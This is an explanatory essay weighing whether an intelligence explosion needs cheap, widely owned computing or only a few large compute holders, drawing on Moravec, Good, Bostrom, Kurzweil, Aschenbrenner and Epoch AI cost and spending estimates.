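# Does an intelligence explosion need cheap, widely available computing, or is concentrated computing enough?

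## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the work of improving AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided people could keep it under control.

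Later writers set a lower bar than a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, says the process can begin once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. The improvements can come from better software, better chip designs, or robots and factories that make more chips. These routes have very different delays, since training a new leading model takes about three months, putting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Any such feedback loop produces an initial burst of progress, but the burst becomes an explosion only if each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

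People have argued about the cost of such machines since the idea was first discussed. In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. I. J. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, and he expected the first to be exceedingly expensive. Bowden was asking whether a machine could be cheaper than a person, while Good was asking whether anyone would fund the first one. Much of the later disagreement over cheap computing also arises because people are considering the costs of different things.

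### What the computing is for

Computing capacity, or "compute", has three main uses in AI: training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a large body of data until the model performs well. Experiments happen before and alongside training, and include small runs to test methods, producing artificial training data, and building models that are never released. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's request.

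At three AI companies, most of the money spent on research and development compute went to experiments and other development work, not to the final training runs that produced released models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on running models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that only about $500 million of the research money paid for final runs. It also reports that final runs took 12.3% of research spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The figures measure money, not calculations performed. Three companies are also a small sample, though they differ in country, size and business model.

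In an intelligence explosion, AI models do the research, so inference supplies research labour as well as the product. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company would use 5–10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. On those figures, even if the AI researchers took very little compute to run, the company would still need the larger share for experiments.

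Training and running also differ in where they can take place. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) expected big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to do the learning once. The factory would then copy the result into large numbers of robots with modest processors. A technology can therefore be widely used even if few companies can make it.

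### Cheap for whom, and available to whom

"Cheap and widely available computing" can mean three things. The first is that having an AI system do a task costs less than paying a person to do it. The second is that an ordinary person can afford to own a useful computer. The third is that the world's computing capacity is spread among many owners, none of whom can direct much of it. A cheap home computer has all three properties, which may be why the phrase sounds like one idea.

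A computer's work can be cheap even when hardly any household could buy the computer. Moravec had named about $1,000 as the price at which a machine "brain" would make economic sense. The researcher Katja Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, pointed out that such a brain, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than it could earn. She expected someone to build one by the time it cost around $1 million, which is about what a computer is worth if it lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour. Run day and night for those three years, a million-dollar machine would cost about $38 an hour before electricity and upkeep, less than that worker's wage.

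Today's AI subscriptions show that access to computing, ownership of it and control over it can be separate. OpenAI's products reach around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and none of those users needs to own a specialised chip. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses. Like Anthropic, it rents from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Almost anyone can therefore use the machines cheaply, but several large firms own them, and one company decides what a great many of them do. The power to direct the machines is what matters for an intelligence explosion, so "concentrated compute" here means compute that one or a few organisations can turn to a single purpose, whether they own it or rent it.

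Affordable computers can let people run recent AI models without giving them the means to train new ones, which can remain with a few companies. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run this "open-weight" model at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that fit on a personal computer less than a year behind the most capable models anywhere.

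Computing can also be widely owned without being cheap. Denain and Wu assume rents of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the kind of chip that large developers use, or about $13,000 to $26,000 for a year of continuous use. Moravec's $1,000 would rent one for two to four weeks. If thousands of laboratories and firms each rented or owned a few such chips, there would be no dominant holder, but most people still could not afford them.

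### What it would be for an explosion to matter

The claim that an explosion will not "matter" until computing is cheap is equally vague. It could mean that without cheap computing, AI systems will never start improving AI at a growing pace, or will start much later. It could mean that until computing is cheap, an explosion will not change output, wages and the organisation of firms on a large scale. Or it could mean that an explosion will not change who can coerce whom, or who can do serious harm, until then.

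An explosion inside one company could shift power before most businesses had changed anything. Forethought considers this possible if software improvements alone can drive the explosion, because whoever has the most chips and the best methods could then pull far ahead, leaving power with one country or even one firm. The economy could also change without an explosion, if human-designed models took over a large share of office work at a low price.

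Concentrated computing gives one organisation an advantage that others may be unable to check, while wide access puts harmful capabilities into more hands. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a single "oracle" to be set up eventually under United Nations control, because even a few separate machines might come into conflict.

### One fleet, or one chip each

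Comparing concentrated and dispersed computing of the same total capacity shows what depends on the amount of computing and what depends on its arrangement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, which is just under 10<sup>15</sup> (a thousand trillion) arithmetic operations a second in the number format common in training. One organisation directing all 1.7 million H100-equivalents would have the same total capacity as 1.7 million people with one H100 each.

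The largest single experiment differs enormously. Epoch AI's estimate for the training of GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model released in early 2025, is 40,000 to 100,000 H100s working for 90 to 165 days. The single fleet has room for between 17 and 42 such runs side by side. One chip would need something like 10,000 to 45,000 years to get through the same work. Smaller models do not rescue the lone owner. At 35% of peak speed, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for this kind of training, one chip performs about 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year. Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4o, an earlier and lighter OpenAI model, is 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly a thousand times as many. (No company gives its whole fleet to one run, of course. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers.)

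With one chip each, 1.7 million people can make 1.7 million independent attempts. Each attempt has to be small, such as trying a new training method on a miniature model or adapting an existing open-weight model to a new task. The organisation with the fleet could run the same number of small trials, but it could not easily make them independent. Its managers would choose among the proposals, and an idea they all thought foolish would get no chips, whereas one of 1.7 million owners might try it anyway. How much this independence matters depends on whether AI research advances mainly through unlikely ideas or through large tests of likely ones.

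Separate owners could try to pool their chips over the internet, and people were already doing something like this in the 1990s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a project in which a hundred thousand volunteers would install a screen saver that let a central computer hand out pieces of a calculation. The project's target was 10 trillion operations a second, at a time when the fastest supercomputer managed 1.5 trillion. Bostrom added that the method works best on tasks that divide easily, such as searching through possible keys to break a code. Training a large model is harder, because the chips have to exchange results throughout the run, and home connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. A count in H100-equivalents doesn't reflect this difficulty, since it adds up peak speeds and leaves out the links between chips.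 Where pooling does work, the organiser hands out the tasks and so decides what the volunteers' machines calculate, even though the volunteers still own them.

The remaining difference is who decides how the computing is used. The head of a single fleet can move most of it to one problem within days, keep the results private, or call a halt. Nobody can do any of this when the computers have 1.7 million separate owners. An ambitious company cannot direct them all toward one goal, and a cautious government would have great trouble stopping them.

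### The positions

Moravec holds that machines with human-like performance will not appear until they cost less than people. Their arrival therefore depends on the price of machine work, which he states as the price of a machine. He was writing about human-level machines, not an intelligence explosion, but an explosion can't happen if nobody builds the machines. Grace applies the same economic test with a threshold of about $1 million, a thousand times higher than Moravec's.

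A related position is that AI progress depends on the computers researchers themselves use. Moravec had argued that AI stalled for thirty years because a typical AI workstation of 1990 was no faster than the supercomputers the field's pioneers had used in 1960. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec was claiming that the median researcher's computer sets the pace. If it does, whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends on many laboratories having affordable machines, however powerful the largest machine is.

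Good's view directly contradicts Moravec's, since both concern whether an explosion occurs. Good imagined one very costly machine and judged that it would be "cheap at the price". On this view, both the explosion and the shift in power could happen before machines are affordable or widely owned, because a few large budgets can pay for the work that starts the process.

Other writers hold that little changes until businesses and households use the technology widely. They are describing how cheap machine work and its slow adoption affect the economy. They can be right about that, and Good can still be right about whether an intelligence explosion occurs.

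Software improvements may also stall, so that an explosion would need far more chips than exist. Forethought takes this possibility seriously, and links both whether an explosion happens and how concentrated power becomes to ownership spread across the supply chain. Mines, power stations, chip factories and toolmakers in many countries would each control something essential to the process, so power would be less concentrated even if no ordinary person owned any of the chips.

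## The case that computing must first become affordable

In 1998 Moravec believed that the largest computers were already approaching the power of a human brain, but that nobody would use one to imitate a person until such machines became much cheaper.

### The twenty-million-dollar imitation

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina seemed to detect edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he calculated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

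Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to process chess moves as fast as Deep Blue's special chips did. That is a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to a problem as odd as chess.

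The most powerful supercomputers of the day managed a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. They were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it in about a decade. But he asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to imitate one person when real people were plentiful and cost much less. The machines had better uses, mostly simulations of physical systems, which had no cheaper substitute. Using a machine to imitate a person would mean giving up its most valuable other use, which economists call an opportunity cost.

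This is the reasoning behind his threshold of about $1,000 for a machine "brain". Computer performance seemed to be doubling every twelve months, and on the trend of the time he expected suitable machines in the 2020s. He meant the argument to cover research as well as use: AI researchers would have to wait until they could afford the power. (His claim that AI had stalled because researchers' own computers had stalled is a separate one.)

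By 2015 computing had become cheap enough to test part of this argument. Grace converted Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power into the units of her price survey and found that this much computing cost about $3 an hour. On the same figures, it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Yet no machine could do such a worker's job. Either matching the brain takes far more computing than Moravec thought, or the programs lagged behind the hardware.

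Larger estimates of the brain's computing power leave the test unresolved. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published estimates of the computing needed to emulate a brain, which means copying its workings in detail rather than just matching its abilities. Grace estimated that, at 2015 prices, running their three most plausible versions would cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. If Moravec's much lower figure was right, affordable computing was not enough to produce human-like machines. It could still have been necessary, depending on how low the price has to go.

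### Kurzweil's two dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also measured progress by how much computing $1,000 would buy. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted a "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, for about 2045. AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's estimates, reconstructs the calculation behind that date in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

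Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second in the early 2030s. He expected the world's annual spending on computing to rise from about $100 billion when he wrote to $1 trillion by 2030. At that price, one year's spending would buy at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second. He estimated that a single human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, and all living human brains together about 10<sup>26</sup>. On these figures, the computers produced each year from the early 2030s would match the computing capacity of all living human brains combined.

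Kurzweil didn't count this as the singularity because he thought it too small an expansion of intelligence. He put the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second. A trillion dollars would then buy 10<sup>35</sup>, a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined.

In Kurzweil's forecast, $1 trillion buys computing equivalent to all human brains in the early 2030s, and $1,000 buys the same amount in the mid-2040s. The gap between the dates comes entirely from the choice of budget. For computing to become a billion times cheaper in about thirteen years, the amount a dollar buys must grow almost fivefold every year. Epoch AI (2026) reports much slower growth for AI chips, whose performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. At that pace, $1,000 would buy that much computing about 52 years after $1 trillion did.

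AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no clear reason for waiting until machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The figure might serve as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. But it is hard to see why doubling the world's thinking capacity in the early 2030s would fail to transform anything. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil expects brain research to produce the necessary software quickly, but never compares software and hardware progress in years.

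Kurzweil's later date gives little support to the idea that computing must become affordable. In the reconstruction, $1,000 is only a unit of measurement, and he is waiting for an enormous total amount of computing. He expected machines with human-level intelligence by 2029, well before either date. If those machines could do AI research, an intelligence explosion could begin while $1,000 still bought only a small fraction of the computing he required for the singularity.

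### What a machine could cost and still match a wage

Moravec cared about price because he was comparing machines with wages, but a machine can cost far more than $1,000 and still be no more expensive than a worker. In Grace's example, a machine lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour. At 40 hours a week, the worker would earn $312,000 in that time, so a buyer could pay up to that much for the machine without losing money. If there is enough work to keep the machine busy through nights and weekends, it replaces a little over four such workers, and the buyer breaks even at about $1.3 million.

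The table sets out this arithmetic for several prices. It leaves out electricity, repairs and interest.

| Price of the machine | Cost per hour at 40 hours a week | Cost per hour, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (Moravec's threshold) | $0.16 | $0.04 |
| $312,000 | $50 | $12 |
| $1 million (Grace's threshold) | $160 | $38 |
| $1.3 million | $211 | $50 |
| $20 million (Moravec's supercomputer) | $3,205 | $761 |

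Moravec was right about the supercomputer, which would have cost fifteen times as much as the worker even if it ran day and night. But his $1,000 price is as far off in the other direction, since at a wage of $50 an hour the machine would earn it back in 20 hours of work. If performance per dollar doubles every year, as he assumed, buyers who can pay $312,000 get their machine about eight years before buyers who can pay $1,000, and those who can pay $1.3 million get it about ten years before them. At the $50 wage, his own test would have moved his forecast from the 2020s to the 2010s.

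Grace wrote that she did not understand Moravec's position well. He may have been thinking about scarcity as well as wages, since he called the supercomputer a "rare" asset. When only a few machines exist, using one for an ordinary person's job takes it away from the physicists. Once manufacturers will build another at the same price, the physicists lose nothing, and the buyer only has to compare the price with the wage. Machines can become plentiful in this sense long before they cost $1,000 each.

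### Work with no wage to compare

A wage limits what a buyer will pay for a machine only if a person could do the work instead. The owners of the supercomputers Moravec himself cites paid tens of millions of dollars for simulations because there was no cheaper way to get them. Buyers of a machine that could do intellectual work beyond any person would likewise decide what to pay based only on what the results were worth.

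A single result in AI research can be worth a great deal because it applies to every machine that uses it. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. A method that let Anthropic do the same work for 1% less would save about $400 million a year. That is enough to buy twenty of Moravec's supercomputers, and four times the $100 million budget that Bostrom, writing in the same year as Moravec, used as his yardstick.

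This reasoning has a limit. If a human researcher could find the same improvement, the company would have little reason to spend more on a machine than on the researcher, however valuable the improvement was. But the best AI researchers are expensive. Epoch AI describes Meta offering them "enormous compensation packages" in 2025. A $20 million machine that lasts three years would cost as much as one researcher paid about $6.7 million a year.

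Companies also pay far more for computing than they would pay a person to do the same task when they want to find out what a method can do. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) mention in *The Price of Progress* that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. The same money would have bought 60 hours of work at $50 an hour. The result showed that more computing could let a model solve problems that earlier models had failed, though OpenAI had no use for the solved puzzles themselves.

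Opportunity cost could eventually favour AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, relays an argument for this by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks computing is cheap compared with human labour partly because AI can't yet do many things that the best people can. Once it can, he expects demand for the most valuable work to raise chip prices until trivial uses, such as generating short videos, are no longer worth the cost. He expects this to last until robots take over much of chip production and bring prices down. In 1998 physical simulations were a more valuable use of the computer than an artificial human, but on Patel's account AI that does the work of top people would be worth more than almost any other use.

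The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the likeliest cause, because both were buying computing faster than the industry could expand. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one, possibly well above the usual rate. Higher rents make it harder for a small laboratory to afford experiments, but they did not deter OpenAI and Anthropic, whose demand was growing fastest and which expected enough revenue or investment to cover the cost.

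### What machine work costs now

Machines have been cheaper than people at answering some kinds of question since at least early 2025. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of the questions correctly at a cost of about 30 cents each. At $50 an hour, 30 cents pays for 22 seconds of a person's time, and few scientists could read and answer such a question that quickly. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, did about as well for $0.0004 a question. This 725-fold drop wasn't needed to make the machine cheaper than a scientist, but it allowed people to ask hundreds of times as many questions for the same money.

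The example comes from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, written with Luke Emberson, which tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of matching a new record score falls by about 66% a quarter at first (equivalent to roughly 75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter after two years (roughly fivefold a year). One explanation the researchers offer for the faster initial fall is that developers can charge extra for a capability while nobody else has it. They also warn that companies may tune models to well-known tests, in which case the price of a score could fall faster than the price of useful work.

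Gundlach and colleagues find a somewhat slower decline. They calculated what each model cost to run on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used, the short chunks of text by which companies charge, by the lowest price on the market. Among the models that offered the best value, they estimate that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on science questions and competition mathematics between April 2024 and November 2025. Their results for software engineering were similar but much less certain, because they had data on only 19 models.

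Most of this fall did not come from cheaper chips. Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to running costs because any company can offer them. After removing the effect of better hardware, they found that improved methods alone cut the price of a given score by a factor of about three each year. Machine work can therefore become cheap while computing stays expensive, if each task needs less computing.

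While the price of a given level of performance fell sharply, using the best available models became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running them on the tests rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because the models grew larger and produced more text while reasoning. On the science exam, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending per question.

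The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI models to remain expensive to run. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer answers. A developer pays for training once, but longer answers cost more every time someone uses the model. Ord also estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more computing when a model is used would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this estimate are limited, and that the cost of any given capability falls quickly once a model has reached it.

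Prices per token have fallen less dramatically. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model capability. Zhu estimated that, for the same capability, the price of a token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, since companies hardly changed what they charged for existing ones. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026. Chip rents were rising in the same period, though Zhu does not connect the two.

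Zhu's 40% and Roodman's thirteenfold fall are compatible because they measure different things. Zhu tracks posted prices per token across the market. Roodman and Emberson track the lowest cost of getting a correct answer, so their figure also reflects models that need fewer tokens. The cost of a finished task is the better measure for a buyer deciding whether to replace a worker, but Zhu's data don't show how it has changed. An early version of the study included a result on the price per completed task, which Zhu withdrew in November 2026. Its token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the price had risen or fallen.

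Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares machine costs with human pay more directly. It estimates the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of finishing within a fixed fraction of what a person would charge. A model is less likely to succeed on longer tasks, but when it succeeds, it is more likely to stay within budget, because the person's bill grows with the length of the task. Redwood estimates these two probabilities separately and multiplies them. It tests budgets from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the human cost to see whether a tighter budget greatly slows the growth in task length. For a worker paid $50 an hour, that is $12.50 down to $1.56 per hour of human work. Fast growth even on the smallest budget would mean that models will soon do long tasks cheaply.

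Even if machines were cheap, employers would not use them for most jobs unless they could do the work well enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Moravec imagined a machine that could do a person's work but cost too much, whereas the models of 2026 do some tasks very cheaply, such as answering exam questions, but cannot do the whole job well enough.

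### How long a high price lasts

Moravec's argument could still apply to capabilities that have yet to appear. The first AI system able to do some kind of research might, for example, cost 100 times as much as the people who do it now. The table shows how long that cost would take to fall to their wage at each of the rates above, assuming the rate stays constant.

| What gets cheaper | Yearly change | Years to become 100 times cheaper |
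|---|---|---|
| The cheapest way to reach a test score (Roodman) | 13 times cheaper | 1.8 |
| A test score from the best-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 times cheaper | 2 to 2.9 |
| A token at constant capability (Zhu) | 40% cheaper | 9 |
| AI chips alone (Epoch AI) | 49% more performance per dollar | 11.5 |

If the cost of research falls as fast as the cost of answering test questions has, waiting for affordable machines would delay their ordinary use by two or three years. If it falls only as fast as chips improve, the delay would be more than a decade. The first estimate is probably too optimistic, because a model can answer an exam question in one attempt, while a research project involves long experiments that need their own computing.

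In either case, the delay applies only to buyers who will use the system only if it costs less than a human worker's wage. A company that could use the expensive system to improve its next models might start immediately, because even at 100 times a researcher's pay, a small improvement across all its computing could cover the cost. Its research would also help lower the price for everyone else.

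## The case that a few large holders are enough

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom expected computers as powerful as a human brain to exist for years before any AI researcher could use one. He took Moravec's figure of 100 trillion operations a second as the minimum for human-level AI. If the trend of the time continued, the fastest supercomputer would reach that speed between 2004 and 2008. He allowed up to ten more years, depending on funding, for people working on general AI to get machines that powerful.

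Those ten years reflect a difference in budgets. Bostrom assumed that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, so it would grow 100 to 1,000 times in a decade. A researcher ten years behind the best supercomputer is therefore spending a hundredth to a thousandth as much. The US government had ordered a $94 million computer for its nuclear weapons programme, so the researcher would have about $94,000 to $940,000.

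AI researchers once had much larger computing budgets. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec recalls that they used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $100,000 ones by the early 1980s. By the 1990s many worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Their budgets had shrunk about as fast as computing got cheaper, so the power of their machines had stalled. Either lower prices or a sponsor willing to restore the budgets could get it growing again. Bostrom thought researchers would get powerful machines sooner if funding agencies came to appreciate what AI could do, and that funding would increase greatly once AI reached human level. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) cut his estimate of the delay to "a few years".

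In August 2000 Bostrom added a postscript to the earlier paper, proposing a new way to forecast superintelligence, by how much computing "say, 100 million dollars" would buy. That was about what governments paid for their largest computers, and 100,000 times the $1,000 that Moravec and Kurzweil used. He made the change because IBM was planning a supercomputer, Blue Gene, that would get its speed from a huge number of processors working together. If a buyer can get a faster machine by adding processors, the speed of one processor matters much less than the size of the budget.

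A Blue Gene machine passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, within the period Bostrom had forecast, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Like cheap computing, one large computer had not been enough. This is a weak test, though, because IBM had designed the Blue Gene line to study how proteins fold.

By 2025, AI developers had the large budgets. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on rented computing that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is 163 times Bostrom's yardstick of $100 million a year, without adjusting for inflation. If the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, a buyer with $100 million a year will need about 13 years before it can rent as much as OpenAI did in 2025. The delay that Bostrom expected for all AI researchers now applies only to those outside a few companies.

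### From a fleet of chips to a research staff

The modern argument for concentrated compute starts from the fact that software is easy to copy. Bostrom pointed out in 2000 that once the first artificial mind exists, making another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. A developer that has just trained a model already has a lot of that hardware. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the machines used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes his forecast along with an earlier estimate of about 300,000 copies for GPT-4, each producing 10 words a second.

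Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reaches a much larger number in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He assumes that by 2027 a leading developer will have tens of millions of A100-equivalents, each costing $1 an hour. The A100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100 and is about a third as fast. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost 3 cents per thousand tokens, so a dollar, the price of one chip-hour, bought about 33,000 tokens. He expects later leading models to cost about the same, in which case thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour.

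Aschenbrenner converts tokens into people by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion tokens an hour therefore equals the thinking of roughly 170 million people working day and night, which he rounds to 200 million. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million. The same steps give about 15 million for the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

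The weakest step is the estimate of how fast people think. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies on 6% of its compute. AI 2027 puts each copy's thinking speed at 50 times a person's, or 500 words a second. This implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute, which is at least six times Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, since a word is at least one token. The million copies would therefore do the thinking of 50 million people by AI 2027's measure and at least 300 million by Aschenbrenner's.

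A calculation based on computer memory gives smaller numbers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the memory in all the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps on their own) at once, if they used frontier models. A company with a tenth of that memory could run 3 million to 17 million. Aschenbrenner thought perhaps a thousand people across all the leading laboratories were doing most of the work on better methods. Even 3 million agents would outnumber them 3,000 to one, so his argument holds even if the count is far off, provided that the agents can do the researchers' work.

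A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Aschenbrenner estimates that the same chips could support about a million researchers at 100 times human speed, with some loss of total output. The faster researchers would be more useful for work in which each step depends on the last. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the organization's head of economics, Philip Trammell, argues that models of technological growth leave out this limit on dividing up research, and that the limit could delay or prevent a runaway acceleration.

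### From researchers to better models

Aschenbrenner thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate because researchers do nearly all of it on computers. They read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them and interpret the results. Some of the most important ideas were also simple, such as adding a neural network layer's input back to its output, which takes a single line of algebra.

He estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, which would amount to a 100,000-fold improvement over ten years. He expects automated researchers to make those ten years of progress in one. The research workforce would have grown about a millionfold, but he expects progress to be only ten times as fast because the new researchers would have hardly any more chips for experiments than the people they replaced.

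He bases the factor of ten on how much compute human researchers waste. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding trivial bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the informative ones would save three to ten times the compute on most projects. Automated researchers could spend the equivalent of months checking an experiment before running it. They could also learn from every experiment the company had ever run, and so predict many results without testing them. These are guesses about systems that did not exist when he wrote, and economists and AI researchers dispute whether a fixed stock of chips would allow that much acceleration.

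Aschenbrenner doesn't expect an intelligence explosion to happen overnight. If the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate, the people still doing it will slow down the rest. In his slower scenario, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by more than three times in 2027 or 2028, and by ten times or more in 2028 or 2029.

Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised an objection that Aschenbrenner calls perhaps the most compelling he has heard. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to the most capable models. If extra researchers speed up progress so much, the academics should have made more of a difference. Bradbury thinks they haven't because they don't have enough compute.

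Aschenbrenner replies that until recently most academics weren't working on language models, and that those who were lacked detailed knowledge that companies keep secret. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more compute for experiments than OpenAI, but didn't progress much faster.

Bradbury's objection casts doubt on how fast an explosion would be, but it supports the case for concentrated compute. If he is right, thousands of able people with few chips would achieve little, and the companies with the chips have the advantage. Aschenbrenner attributes the advantage largely to private knowledge, but the same companies hold that too, so on either account a researcher with one affordable machine has little chance of competing with them.

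### Whether customers are necessary

Nobody outside the company has to use the new system for any of this to happen. Economists often point out that automating most of an economy's tasks leaves the remaining ones as a bottleneck. Aschenbrenner accepts this for the economy as a whole, but says that only AI research has to be automated for an intelligence explosion to begin. People might still be doing other work, such as cutting hair, in the usual way during the explosion.

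A company in this position would have reasons to keep its best system to itself. It could use the chips that would otherwise serve customers to run automated AI researchers. Releasing the system would show competitors what was possible, and might alarm the public enough that the government intervened. An automated workforce would also make secrecy easier, because a handful of people could direct thousands of copies of the system, and the company could monitor everything the copies wrote.

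Commercial pressure discourages secrecy. Investors want to see users and revenue, and if a company withholds its best model, a competitor with a slightly worse one can take its customers. Competition also reduces the value of a small lead, since many buyers will settle for a cheaper model that is good enough. Employees may leak information, and satellites can photograph a large data centre, although the images don't show what the chips are calculating.

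The income at stake is large. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. In November Epoch AI also reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and about that much every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

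Investors have covered large losses before. Anthropic's projections near the end of 2025 implied expenses of $9.7 billion for the year against revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, leaving a loss of about $5.2 billion. But without customers, investors would have to pay nearly $40 billion for a year of compute at the late 2026 rate, almost eight times that loss.

However, a developer can serve customers and still do its research. It can sell one model while using a better one internally, and use the revenue to buy chips. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and about half for research and development, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for running models.

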